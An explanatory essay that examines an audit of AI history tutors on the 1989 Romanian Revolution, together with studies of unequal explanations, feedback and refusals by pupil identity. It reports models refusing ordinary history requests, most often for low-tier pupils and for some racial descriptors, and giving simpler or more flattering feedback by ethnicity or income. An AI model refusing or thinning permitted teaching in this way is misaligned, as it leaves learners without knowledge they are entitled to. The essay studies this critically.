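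Few people dispute that outline, but there is disagreement about who was in charge of events and who did the shooting. Petrescu (2020), in *One Bloody Regime Change and Three Political Paradoxes*, puts the toll at over 1,100 dead and 3,300 wounded, with more than 850 of the deaths coming after Ceaușescu had fallen. He gives the ratio of victims after the fall to victims before it as about 7 to 1, but his totals for deaths give a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. The new leaders blamed the later shootings on "terrorists" loyal to the old regime. Petrescu also points out that an anti-communist revolution brought second- and third-rank communists to power.

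Supporters of the coup theory take these two oddities as evidence that insiders removed Ceaușescu. In the strong version, party figures and army officers had planned his overthrow beforehand, perhaps with Soviet help, and the crowds gave them cover. In a weaker version, the uprising was genuine but insiders took control of it. Some supporters add that the new leaders prolonged the violence, or the fear of it, to make themselves look indispensable.

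One argument against the strong version is that Romanians had plenty of reason to revolt without help from plotters. Petrescu describes a decade of rationed food, fuel and electricity that left most people thinking about "biological survival". He attributes the regime's collapse to a combination of this economic decline, the loss of belief in its ideology, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow, the example of neighbouring countries, and the history of relations between the Romanian state and society. Hall (2025), in *A former CIA analyst (2000-2024) on the Romanian Revolution of December 1989*, argues that the provincial uprising and the change of leadership depended on each other, because there might have been no rising in Bucharest without Timișoara, and Ceaușescu's regime would probably have crushed Timișoara if he had stayed in power.

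The dispute has also reached the courts. In 2022 Romanian military prosecutors issued an indictment over the killings, and in 2024 one of the prosecutors, Cătălin Ranco Pițu, published a book on the case. Hall and a colleague, Andrei Ursu, have a copy of the prosecutors' file, and Hall compares Pițu's claims with it on his website, The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989.

A good lesson on 1989 should therefore mention the coup theory and explain why it is contested. Simply counting mentions wouldn't measure a lesson's quality, because a tutor that states the strong version of the theory as fact would score higher than one that carefully explains Gorbachev's influence without using the word "coup".

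### Four models, five pupils and three questions

*Anonymized Dataset for: The Paternalistic Filter in LLM-Mediated History Education* (2026), the public record of the data, describes the audit's design. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's LLaMA, DeepSeek, and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developers of all four model families let anyone download the weights, so a small company could cheaply build a tutor on one of these models.

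The audit tested each model with five personas: a baseline pupil, a Roma pupil, a Hungarian pupil, a "top-tier" pupil and a "low-tier" pupil. The descriptions went into the system prompt, where many real tutors also put a stored profile. The file defining all five is little more than a kilobyte, or about 40 words per pupil.

The models then received three prompts. One asked for a general explanation of the revolution and another for its causes and consequences. The last asked for an "epistemic justification" score from 1 to 10, apparently a rating of how well supported an account is. Four models, five personas and three prompts make 60 combinations, so 1,800 replies would give 30 per combination if the researchers divided them equally.

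The audit's basic design is sound. It is a paired test, in which the question stays the same while the pupil changes, and it covers the kind of history a Romanian school would teach. The researchers also repeated the prompts many times, which matters because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. But they invented the pupils and queried the models directly through their programming interfaces, so the test didn't include the lesson materials and extra filters that a finished product may have.

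The choice of personas also limits how well the audit can separate the effects of ethnicity and class. Two of the five personas vary ethnicity and two vary social position, but the audit does not include a pair of Roma pupils, one well off and one poor. A difference in results between the Roma pupil and the top-tier pupil could come from ethnicity, class or both.

### The four patterns

Popovici and colleagues report four patterns, which they group under the name epistemic paternalism:

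| Name of the pattern | What the models did | Pupils affected | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential refusal | Blocked requests | Low-tier | 76.7% of requests |
| Epistemic gatekeeping | Left out geopolitical complexity, such as the coup theory | "Marginalized learners" | Threefold reduction |
| Agency theft | Used more words about victimhood for each word about politics | Roma, compared with "elite peers" | Fivefold, in models such as LLaMA |
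| Elite hermeneutics | Withheld confidence and justification scores | "Low-resource" profiles | No figure in the abstract |

The paper concludes that safety tuning acts as a "paternalistic filter" and results in a form of hermeneutical injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker.

The refusal figure concerns class, while the result for Roma pupils concerns vocabulary in cases where the tutor answered. The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that tutors refused three Roma pupils in four, although the paper's subtitle could easily give that impression by putting "Differential Refusal" and "Marginalized Romanian Students" side by side. The abstract also gives no separate result for the Hungarian pupil, which is a pity because the revolution began with a Hungarian pastor, so this pupil's identity overlaps with the subject of the lesson.

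### What the 76.7% could be a percentage of

The abstract gives the refusal rate without a count. If each combination of model, persona and prompt has 30 replies, the same percentage fits several possibilities:

| Replies covered by the figure | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 23 of 30 | 59% to 88% |
| Two models, one prompt | 46 of 60 | 65% to 86% |
| One model, all three prompts | 69 of 90 | 67% to 84% |
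| Four models, one prompt | 92 of 120 | 68% to 83% |
| Four models, all three prompts | 276 of 360 | 72% to 81% |

The right-hand column gives the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that would fit an observed proportion:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of replies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula treats the replies as independent, so it overstates the precision when they all answer the same prompt.

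These rows are all calculated from the size of the dataset, not reported as results. There is a slight reason to suspect the small group, because any proportion of 30 replies is a whole number of thirtieths, whereas only about one in twelve of the possible totals out of 360 equals a whole number of thirtieths. But the abstract attributes the blocking to "safety-aligned models" in the plural, which is evidence against the small group.

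If the figure covers all 360 low-tier replies, these models routinely fail poor pupils who ask about 1989. If it covers only 30 replies from one model to one prompt, it shows a problem with that combination alone, and changing the model or the wording might remove it.

A rate of 76.7% across four models on an ordinary school subject would be far above any rate Poole-Dayan and colleagues found with exam questions, and the very high rates in the abortion survey came from a single small model. The figure therefore more plausibly describes a narrower group of replies.

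A refusal rate for low-tier pupils also can't establish differential refusal without a rate to compare it with. If the models blocked 23 of 30 low-tier requests and none of the top-tier pupil's 30, chance could not reasonably explain the gap. If they blocked 20 of the top-tier pupil's requests, there would be little difference to explain, though the tutors would be refusing both groups often. With groups this small, a standard exact test would detect a difference only if the other group had 14 refusals or fewer. Popovici and colleagues call the pattern differential, so they presumably found a lower rate for other pupils, but the abstract doesn't report it.

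The label "blocked" could cover several kinds of reply. For example, Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), counted both stock apologies and the rare cases in which no text came back, though an empty reply may be a technical fault. Labels can also be wrong. If they were wrong as often here as in the study by Zahraei and colleagues, only about 17 of 23 apparent refusals would be real. The error could also be larger for one persona than another if the tutor hedges more with some pupils.

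A table of refusals by model, persona and prompt would settle most of these questions, and anyone can compile one from the public file of replies.

### How the other patterns depend on refusals

A refused pupil hears nothing about the coup theory, so refusals alone can produce a gap in coverage. Suppose that a tutor never refuses top-tier pupils and refuses low-tier pupils at a rate r, but gives the same lesson to everyone it answers. Mentions of the coup theory will then be more common for top-tier pupils by a factor of

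1 / (1 − r)

If tutors almost never refused the better-off pupils, a refusal rate of two thirds for low-tier pupils would be enough to produce the reported threefold gap. A rate of 76.7% would produce a gap of about 4.3. So if both reported figures came from the same replies, the low-tier pupils who did get answers must have heard about the coup theory more often than the others. That would be a strange result for a study of gatekeeping, so the two figures more likely cover different models, prompts or pupils. Popovici and colleagues do describe the affected group differently, as "marginalized learners" in general. To show that tutors simplify history for some pupils, an auditor has to leave out the refusals and compare only the answers.

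The word "threefold" also leaves out the underlying counts. A fall from 27 mentions in 30 replies to 9 in 30 would be a serious loss, but a fall from 9 in 30 to 3 in 30 is also threefold, and a gap that size turns up by chance about one time in ten.

The vocabulary result is a ratio of ratios, which can be unstable. For each group of replies, the researchers divide the number of words about victimhood by the number about politics. If the top-tier pupil's lesson has 2 victimhood words and 20 political ones, its ratio is 0.1. If the Roma pupil's lesson has 5 and 10, its ratio is 0.5, which is five times as high. But 2 victimhood words and 4 political ones would also give 0.5. Only reading the replies would show whether her lesson contained more about suffering or just less about power.

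Some of the extra words may also be justified. One of the prompts asked about consequences, and for Roma communities the consequences of 1989 included mob attacks in the early 1990s. A tutor that mentions these attacks to a Roma pupil is giving her relevant history. It would be open to objection if it dropped the politics to make room for them, or if it told only Roma pupils about them. "Agency theft" is a strong name for a word count, and it is fair only if the tutor describes Roma as affected by events but not as participants in them.

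The researchers also measured hesitation and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Teachers sometimes use the ratio as a rough guide to vocabulary richness, but it is a poor way to compare pupils whose answers differ in length. It falls as texts get longer, because common words repeat, so a dismissive two-sentence reply can have a higher ratio than a good lesson.

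### What else might explain the gaps

#### Ability and poverty in the personas

A model may treat a low "tier", like the village school in the Timișoara example, as a sign of low ability, and might then leave out the coup theory to keep the lesson manageable. This would still be unequal treatment, since nobody has tested the pupil's ability, but the cause would be a misguided attempt at teaching, not safety tuning. This explanation fits the loss of complexity better than the outright refusals, because a tutor responding to apparent low ability should simplify its answer rather than withhold it.

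The Roma persona has a similar problem, even if it doesn't mention money or schooling. In *Education and Selection into Ethnic Identification*, Mitrut, Kreindler and colleagues linked Romanian census data to birth records to see how people change the ethnicity they report. The share who identified as Roma fell from 80% among people with no education to 40% among those who had studied beyond secondary school. They estimate that Romania has three to six times as many Roma graduates at that level as official data show. Most Romanians in their survey didn't know about this pattern.

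A model trained on text by people who believe that educated Roma hardly exist would learn the same thing, though Mitrut and colleagues studied people, not models. If a model has learned this, the word "Roma" already implies a poor and badly schooled pupil. An auditor would need to add a Roma pupil with excellent marks at a selective school to see whether the label still changes the lesson.

#### Reluctance to give a score

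A third of the replies were to a prompt asking for a score from 1 to 10. Chatbots often decline to score contested questions, and some decline more often for certain users, as Gemini did with conservative personas in the election-survey study. If most of the refusals behind the 76.7% figure came from the scoring prompt, the models were mostly declining to grade history, which is a much smaller failing than declining to teach it, since pupils seldom ask for such a score. The refusal result and the withheld scores would then be largely the same finding.

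Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, offer some evidence against a blanket reluctance to answer. Dumitran also worked on the audit. The three researchers asked 13 models to respond to 14 statements about Romanian history with a yes or no, then a rating from 1 to 10, then an essay. Models from all four families in the audit gave ratings, even on subjects as sensitive as the Holocaust in Romania and the loss of Hungarian territory in 1920. But the prompts were very insistent. The rating prompt required a single number with no explanation, and the yes-or-no prompt ruled out "It depends" as a reply. A gentler request in a tutoring session might get a different reaction.

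#### Answers that change from run to run

In the same study, models gave inconsistent answers to roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions even when neither the pupil nor the wording changed. Cocu and colleagues ran every question four times under identical settings. Models gave the same yes or no all four times for 78% of the questions in Romanian, 81% in Russian, and 75% in both English and Hungarian.

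Two of the model families in the audit, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, were among the least consistent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was very inconsistent in Romanian, and the DeepSeek models were also inconsistent in Romanian, English and Hungarian. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout were much more consistent. Thirty repetitions would average out much of this variation, so chance is a weak explanation for a large gap in the audit but a better one for a small gap, particularly in GPT-OSS or DeepSeek.

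Cocu and colleagues found another problem that repetition doesn't help with. Models often agreed with a statement when they had to say yes or no but then gave it a low rating, or disagreed and then gave it a high one. Their answers also varied by language. On the statement that Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable", the Russian answers agreed with the overall consensus only 15% of the time. However, the answers in all four languages were nearly unanimous about the Antonescu regime's responsibility for the Holocaust.

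This makes a score weaker evidence of how a tutor would teach. A tutor might give a low-tier pupil a cautious 5 for some account of 1989 and still explain it to her as fully as to anyone else. Language also matters for the Hungarian persona, because a real Hungarian pupil might well type in Hungarian, and the answers in that language differed most from the Romanian ones. Cocu and colleagues used no personas and no statement about the revolution, so their study can show how unstable the models are but not whether the models treat pupils unequally.

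#### Political restrictions in Chinese models

DeepSeek and Kimi K2 come from China, where rules in force since August 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. A model trained to avoid the Tiananmen protests of June 1989 might also avoid the Timișoara protests six months later, even though a Romanian lesson on how crowds brought down a communist government isn't incitement.

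Pan and Xu measured how such models handle Chinese politics. They asked nine models 145 questions, in 100 separate conversations each. The questions drew on events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, refused 60% of the time. GPT-4o never refused. When the Chinese models did respond, their answers were shorter, and DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

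The difference in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu think government rules are an important cause, but stress that an observational study can't prove it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the model's country of origin.

They didn't ask about Romania or test Kimi, so it is a guess that the same caution extends to the events of 1989 there. Even if it does, it would explain only part of the audit's results. A ban on a subject should affect all five pupils alike, raising every refusal rate without creating a gap between them. The caution could matter more if a model is already close to refusing, because a few words in a pupil's profile might then make it refuse. Refusals concentrated in DeepSeek and Kimi would support this explanation, and refusals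 in GPT-OSS or LLaMA would count against it.

### Models that the audit did not test

The audit included no Claude or Gemini model, and its only OpenAI model was GPT-OSS, which is separate from the models behind ChatGPT. The strongest current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, came out after the researchers published their data. They may well refuse few questions outright, since most of the recent models in the election-survey study rarely refused political questions. Nobody knows whether they give Roma or low-tier pupils the same account of 1989 as other pupils.

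A new audit that counted only refusals could miss the problem in these models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes how OpenAI and other companies are replacing plain refusals with "safe-completions", which answer in general terms and often obscure violence and historical atrocities. The audit could easily count such a reply, like the two vague sentences in the Timișoara example, as an answer.

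## Unequal teaching when nothing is refused

An AI tutor that never refuses can still teach one pupil less than another. It can leave the causes of an event out of a pupil's lesson, or praise her essay without telling her what is wrong with it. The audit of the Romanian Revolution tutors reported gaps in vocabulary and in mentions of the coup theory. The models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested were also less accurate for less educated users.

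Some differences between pupils are good teaching, though, so a study that finds one still has to show that somebody lost by it.

### Adapting the form and cutting the substance

A teacher may use shorter sentences, familiar examples, or a slower pace for a weak reader. These changes affect the form of a history lesson. Its substance is what happened, who did it, why, and where historians disagree.

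A writer can simplify a text a great deal and keep the substance. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) reprints a news story about a meteor shower that a website for English learners published at three levels. The easiest version has very short sentences, but it still says that the shower comes from a comet's dust and that people in China saw about 50 meteors an hour. The hardest version adds details such as the names of the comet and a mountain.

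The reverse is also possible. Suppose two pupils ask how slavery ended in Wallachia and Moldavia, the principalities that later formed Romania. This is a constructed example, and neither answer comes from a real tutor. One pupil reads:

> Nobles, monasteries and the state owned Roma as slaves in these lands for over four hundred years. Some Roma ran away or went to court. Young Romanian writers attacked slavery in print. The last slaves went free in 1856. The new laws paid the owners and gave the freed slaves no land. Historians disagree about whether the state freed them mainly to have more people to tax.

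The other pupil reads:

> Roma were slaves in these lands for over four hundred years. It was a long, sad and difficult time. Many families suffered, but they stayed strong. Then people began to understand that slavery was wrong. The last slaves went free in 1856. Life was still hard after that, but there was new hope. Today, Roma music and traditions are an important part of Romanian culture.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula, a common measure of reading difficulty, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

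0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Each answer has 7 sentences, 65 words and 96 syllables, so both score about 5.5. The Gunning Fog Index, which counts words of three or more syllables, rates the vaguer answer as harder (8.0 against 6.8). But the pupil who gets the vaguer answer learns that "people" changed their minds, while the other pupil learns who owned the slaves, who opposed slavery, who got the money, and that historians still argue about the motives.

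*An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025) uses the term "selective narration" for texts that give the dominant account of the past and sideline contested interpretations. The vaguer answer omits even more, since it gives hardly any account at all.

Form and substance are not always easy to tell apart. A teacher with ten minutes and a class of eleven-year-olds might reasonably leave out the historians' disagreement. But she would leave it out for the whole class, or for pupils whose work showed that they weren't ready for it. A tutor that leaves it out because of a pupil's school or ethnicity has no evidence that the pupil isn't ready.

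### Simpler explanations for poorer students

Most research on unequal explanations measures reading difficulty. Weissburg and colleagues tested nine models as teachers, giving the model just one of 27 student characteristics, such as "low-income" or "physically disabled". In one task the model chose among ready-made explanations at different levels, and in the other it wrote its own.

To compare characteristics, they convert each one's average level F into a score relative to its category (income, religion and so on):

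Z = (F − category mean) / category standard deviation

Mean Absolute Bias is the average size of Z, ignoring its sign, and Maximum Difference Bias is the gap between the highest and lowest Z. In the three models tested most fully (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B), income had the highest Mean Absolute Bias, and income and disability had the highest Maximum Difference Bias. Sex and race had the lowest bias on both measures.

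These scores are a poor measure of how much a student loses. Taken literally, the formula divides by the spread between the groups, so a category with only two groups would always have a mean bias of 1, whether the groups were a tenth of a grade or ten grades apart.

The low figure for race also leaves out refusals, which Weissburg and colleagues removed before calculating the bias. In the choosing task, Llama refused more than 90% of the time for students described as "black" or "native american", and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. An audit would have to cover both the refusals, which were the worst treatment in the study, and the remaining answers, which were also unequal.

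The bias didn't always follow the stereotype. GPT-4o chose harder news stories for disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but wrote simpler explanations for them. Its written answers sometimes differed in substance too. For example, it explained exchange rates to a low-income student with apples and oranges, and to a high-income student with international business and investments. A student who never gets beyond the fruit example has not learned how currencies work, though it is a good way to start explaining exchange.

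The prompts nearly invited stereotypes, since they asked the model to estimate a student's abilities from only a label. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used fuller profiles of Indian and American science and engineering students. Income affected the explanations in all four models tested, and explanations for the most and least privileged profiles were up to 2.55 school grades apart.

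Some of these profiles also included good evidence of ability. The Indian Institutes of Technology admit students through a very competitive examination, yet students there with low incomes or from disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged peers did. This makes it harder to defend the gap as a sensible guess about what a student can follow. It also suggests that excellent marks might not fully protect a poor Roma pupil from getting simpler explanations, though nobody has tested that.

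### How tutors guide a struggling pupil

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tutors guide pupils equally well through a whole conversation. It used 907 mathematics questions and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. The five tutors were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B (a version of Qwen with extra training in teaching), a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-5-mini.

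The pupil was always the same small Llama model, playing a struggling, unmotivated teenager. In the main test, only the tutor received the learner cue, in a sentence such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." The cue had nine versions: female or male, native-born or immigrant, English or another first language, and low, middle or high income. The tutor and pupil talked for up to ten turns.

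Another model judged whether, in each turn, the tutor spotted the pupil's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the pupil something to do, and corrected her gently. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Four further measures covered the length of the conversation, the length of the tutor's turns, how often the tutor asked questions, and how much it talked compared with the pupil.

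For each measure, Zhao and colleagues compared two groups on the same questions and ranked the differences by size:

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

W⁺ is the sum of the ranks where one group scored higher, and W⁻ is the sum where the other did. An r of 0 means no overall difference, and they treat 0.10 or more in either direction as meaningful. These are the gaps on the five teaching measures, ignoring direction, with the averages calculated here from the published results for each tutor and subject:

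| Learner cue | Average gap | Average without DeepSeek | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.281 (DeepSeek, physics) |
| Income | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.184 (GPT-5-mini, physics) |
| Immigration | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.216 (DeepSeek, physics) |
| Gender | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.193 (GPT-5-mini, physics) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration cause larger gaps than gender and income. The most extreme results support this, but the averages support it only for language, and immigration has the smallest gap once DeepSeek is left out.

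In the detailed results for gender, income and first language, about 180 of the 225 confidence intervals include zero, so those comparisons show no clear difference. About 43 exclude zero, compared with about 11 expected by chance, which suggests that the tutors did treat some pupils differently. But they didn't consistently favour one group. When the cue was first language, the physics results for spotting mistakes were −0.63 for DeepSeek and +0.40 for TutorRL, so the two tutors favoured opposite groups.

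Better tutors were not fairer. Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhao and colleagues consider the weakest tutor, had the smallest gaps when told about the pupil directly. Training models to teach had mixed results. In physics, TutorRL's gap was smaller than the original Qwen's in how gently it corrected pupils (0.163 against 0.294), but larger in spotting their mistakes (0.212 against 0.150).

Gaps also remained in a test that replaced the stated identity with only a name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. In physics, Llama had an average gap of 0.205 between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. Because the test used only four names, some of this gap could be a reaction to a particular name.

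In a further test, researchers told the pupil model its gender and sometimes told the tutor the opposite. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps were larger when the two genders didn't match. This suggests that the gaps depend on what the tutor is told about a pupil, and not just on how the pupil writes.

EduFair-Bench does not cover history, and its measures would need to change if it did. It marks a tutor down for giving away the answer, because pupils can work out an equation for themselves. A history tutor that kept asking guiding questions might score well but teach very little, since pupils can't work out facts such as who owned slaves in Moldavia.

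### More praise and less criticism

Essay feedback is closer to history teaching, because historians also have to support a claim with evidence and answer objections to it. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They gave each model the same essays several times and changed only a sentence describing the student. These are some of the words that became more or less common:

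| Student described as | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | No description | spelling, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, vocabulary | evidence, claim, counterargument |
| Black | White | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, grammar |
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | error, unclear, proofread | nuanced, depth, potential |

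The feedback for Hispanic students resembled the feedback for English learners, although the essays were identical and the description didn't mention their English. Black students got more praise and less criticism. Tan and colleagues point out that human teachers do this too, sometimes because they fear seeming racist.

If a tutor calls a student's essay on the 1989 revolution "powerful" and doesn't mention that it lacks evidence, the comment may be kind, but the student will probably make the same mistake in her next essay.

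To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues counted how often the 20 words most typical of each description appeared. These words rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted when the student was described as an English learner, and from 1.0% to 2.9% when the student was described as Black. Some increase was almost inevitable because the researchers had picked the words from the same feedback they used for the count, so the word lists are better evidence than the percentages. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave only a name.

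Tan and colleagues accept some adaptation, and think it may be better than ignoring who the student is. An English learner may well want help with verb tenses. The problem is that she got less help with her argument, and neither she nor her teacher would know that the description had caused the difference.

Other studies also find that feedback changes with the student, but their results sometimes differ on how. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on the student's race, class and type of school. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that feedback was more personal when a text contained female cues, as Tan and colleagues did. But it also found this feedback more directive, whereas Tan and colleagues found words such as "consider" and "may" more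 often in feedback for girls.

### Stereotypes about who learns

In Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), *Laissez-Faire Harms*, researchers including Faye-Marie Vassel of Stanford collected 500,000 very short stories from five models released by 2023. Some of the prompts asked for a star student who helps a struggling one, without mentioning race or gender. The models chose the names:

| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
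|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |

These models are old, and writing a story about Maria is different from teaching her. Names had smaller effects in the feedback study, so a tutor may not treat a real Maria as unequally as the models did in these stories. But the stories show that the models associated some names with failure even without a description of the pupil.

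A follow-up study, *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), found that only 47 of the 150,000 classroom stories mentioned Native Americans. In more than three quarters of those, Native Americans were a historical subject that someone else was studying.

A history tutor could treat Roma in much the same way, by including them in the lesson only as people to whom things happened. In the fuller of the two constructed answers, only the sentence about Roma who ran away or went to court prevents this. A tutor shortening the answer could easily cut that sentence, and the reading score would hardly change.

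## Which forms of epistemic injustice are involved

Popovici and colleagues call the pattern in their audit hermeneutical injustice. Other philosophers and AI researchers use different names for much the same harm, and the name affects what a tester has to prove. To show testimonial injustice, for example, a tester needs evidence of prejudice, while to show distributive injustice she needs only evidence that one pupil received less than her fair share of knowledge.

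### Fricker's two forms

Most of this work starts from Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In testimonial injustice, a hearer believes a speaker less than she deserves because of a prejudice about her social identity. In Fricker's main example, from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man named Tom Robinson stands trial for raping a white woman. The attacker led with his left fist and Robinson can't use his left hand, but the all-white jury sincerely disbelieves him and convicts.

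In *Lysistrata's Lament*, the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb breaks this account into three conditions: a speaker makes an assertion, a hearer refrains from believing it, and the hearer's motive is a prejudice that lowers the speaker's credibility. A juror who misread a document and disbelieved Robinson only for that reason would be making a mistake but not committing this injustice.

Fricker defines hermeneutical injustice as having a significant area of one's social experience "obscured from collective understanding" because one's group has had too little part in forming shared concepts, an exclusion she calls hermeneutical marginalisation. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, a woman whose boss kept touching her had trouble explaining to anyone what was wrong, and perhaps trouble understanding it herself. This kind of injustice doesn't require a prejudiced hearer. Hermeneutical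 marginalisation can go unnoticed for years, until somebody needs to make sense of an experience and can't.

Neither testimonial nor hermeneutical injustice fits the Timișoara example neatly. The second pupil made no claim that the tutor could disbelieve, and her society has the words to describe soldiers shooting demonstrators.

A tutor comes closer to testimonial injustice when it responds to a pupil's essay, because an essay makes assertions. In the feedback study by Tan and colleagues, models given identical essays wrote less about evidence and counterarguments when a description said that the writer was Hispanic. But commenting on an essay is different from believing it, and none of the studies described so far directly tested whether a tutor doubts a statement from one pupil that it accepts from another.

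Prejudice is also hard to show. For Fricker, a prejudice resists counter-evidence because the person holding it is emotionally invested in it. Models have no obvious emotional investments, but a tester can still check whether they resist counter-evidence. The treatment of the Indian engineering students from poor families is a possible example, because they got simpler explanations even after winning places at the country's most selective institutes.

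### Questions that nobody takes up

In 2010 the philosopher Christopher Hookway described a case that Fricker's definition seems to leave out. A teacher is happy to give a student information, but when the student asks a question that would contribute to the class discussion, he doesn't take it seriously. He may assume that the question is irrelevant, or simpler than it is. This shuts her out of the inquiry, even though he hasn't disbelieved her. Philosophers often call this participatory injustice. Fricker later suggested treating it as a limiting case of testimonial injustice.

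Hookway's case covers only refusals to take a pupil's question seriously as a contribution to discussion. "Why did soldiers fire on demonstrators in Timișoara?" is mainly a request for information, and his teacher would have answered it. "If Ceaușescu had already fled, who was giving the soldiers their orders?" is a contribution, because it challenges the simple account of the revolution. A tutor that answered the first question for every pupil but took the second seriously only from pupils at selective schools would be treating the others as Hookway's teacher did. The Romanian audit can't detect this, because its prompts were all requests for explanations, causes and scores.

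Whitcomb's theory covers both kinds of question. He takes his title from Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, in which Athenian wives ask about the war and their husbands tell them that war is for men. He calls this kind of response interrogative injustice. On his view, someone who asks a question tries to make answering it a new goal of the conversation, and a hearer rejects the question by blocking that goal. Blocking it is an injustice if it comes from an "identity prejudicial inquiry deficit", a prejudiced belief that people like the asker are bad at seeking knowledge. The hearer might think that such people lack the background or skill to follow an answer, or that they tend to ask foolish questions.

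Not every failure to answer is a block. Someone who admits he doesn't know the answer has not obstructed the inquiry, and neither has someone who has a seizure when he hears the question. A tutor's honest "I have no reliable figures for your town" is like the admission of ignorance, and a server error is like the seizure. A refusal on policy grounds is different, especially if the model could have answered accurately, as Zahraei and colleagues found with some survey questions.

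Whitcomb describes several ways to block a question, and tutors already use two of them. They redirect, as Google's tutor did in the electronics lesson, and they criticise the question or the person who asked it, as they do when they refuse on ethical grounds.

A hearer can also resist a question without blocking it, by putting it last, by pursuing it only as far as it serves somebody else's purposes, or by giving a partial answer when a full one was easy. To explain partial answers, Whitcomb borrows some distinctions from the logic of questions. Suppose a pupil asks who gave the order to fire in Timișoara. These replies illustrate the types, whether or not they are true:

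| Type of answer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Just settles the question | Ceaușescu gave the order. |
| Partial | Narrows the possibilities | It was either Ceaușescu or one of his generals. |
| Eliminative | Rules one possibility out | It was not the mayor. |
| Corrective | Denies something the question assumes | Nobody gave an order. |

The tutor's short reply in the Timișoara example, "It was a sad and complicated time", is kindly phrased, but by this standard it isn't even a partial answer, because it rules nothing out. The pupil knows no more about who gave the order than she did before.

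In a shorter essay, *Testimonial Injustice But With Questions* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Whitcomb stresses that resisting a question is often right. A question may assume something pernicious, distract from more important work, or lead to a quarrel that teaches nobody anything. If a pupil asks why Roma chose to become slaves, a good tutor should challenge the word "chose". Whitcomb also cites an experiment by Bloch-Schulman in which philosophy professors resisted a moral question about a story much more than students did. He advises teachers to attend to the social identity of the person whose question they resist, but leaves open what exactly makes resistance unjust.

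In the longer paper, the inquiry deficit is enough to make a refusal unjust. A gap in refusal rates doesn't by itself prove this kind of interrogative injustice. The tester also has to show that a low opinion of the pupil as an inquirer caused the gap. The best evidence of such a cause is that Claude 3 Opus sometimes cited a less educated user's background when it refused an exam question. A tutor that avoided violent topics with younger pupils would not meet that condition, unless it guessed their age from a stereotype.

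The prejudice could also concern the asker's sincerity. Whitcomb mentions that a hearer might think someone is asking to show off, not to learn. Safety tuning could produce a more serious version, because it trains models to look for bad intentions. A tutor that treated a question about secret-police interrogations as curiosity from one pupil and as a threat from another would be resisting the second pupil's question out of prejudice about that pupil's sincerity.

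### Is the coup theory a missing concept?

Popovici and colleagues cite the gap in mentions of the coup theory as part of their evidence for hermeneutical injustice. But Romanians have argued about that theory since 1989, so a pupil who doesn't hear about it from her tutor lacks an idea that her society already has. In Fricker's example, by contrast, women lacked the term "sexual harassment" because it did not yet exist.

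The coup theory also concerns generals and party officials in a year before the pupil was born, not her own social experience. Not knowing it leaves her with a poorer understanding of Romania, which is a loss, but it doesn't make any part of her own life hard to describe. Refusing to explain the anti-Roma violence of the early 1990s to a Roma pupil would be a stronger case, because that violence may have affected her family.

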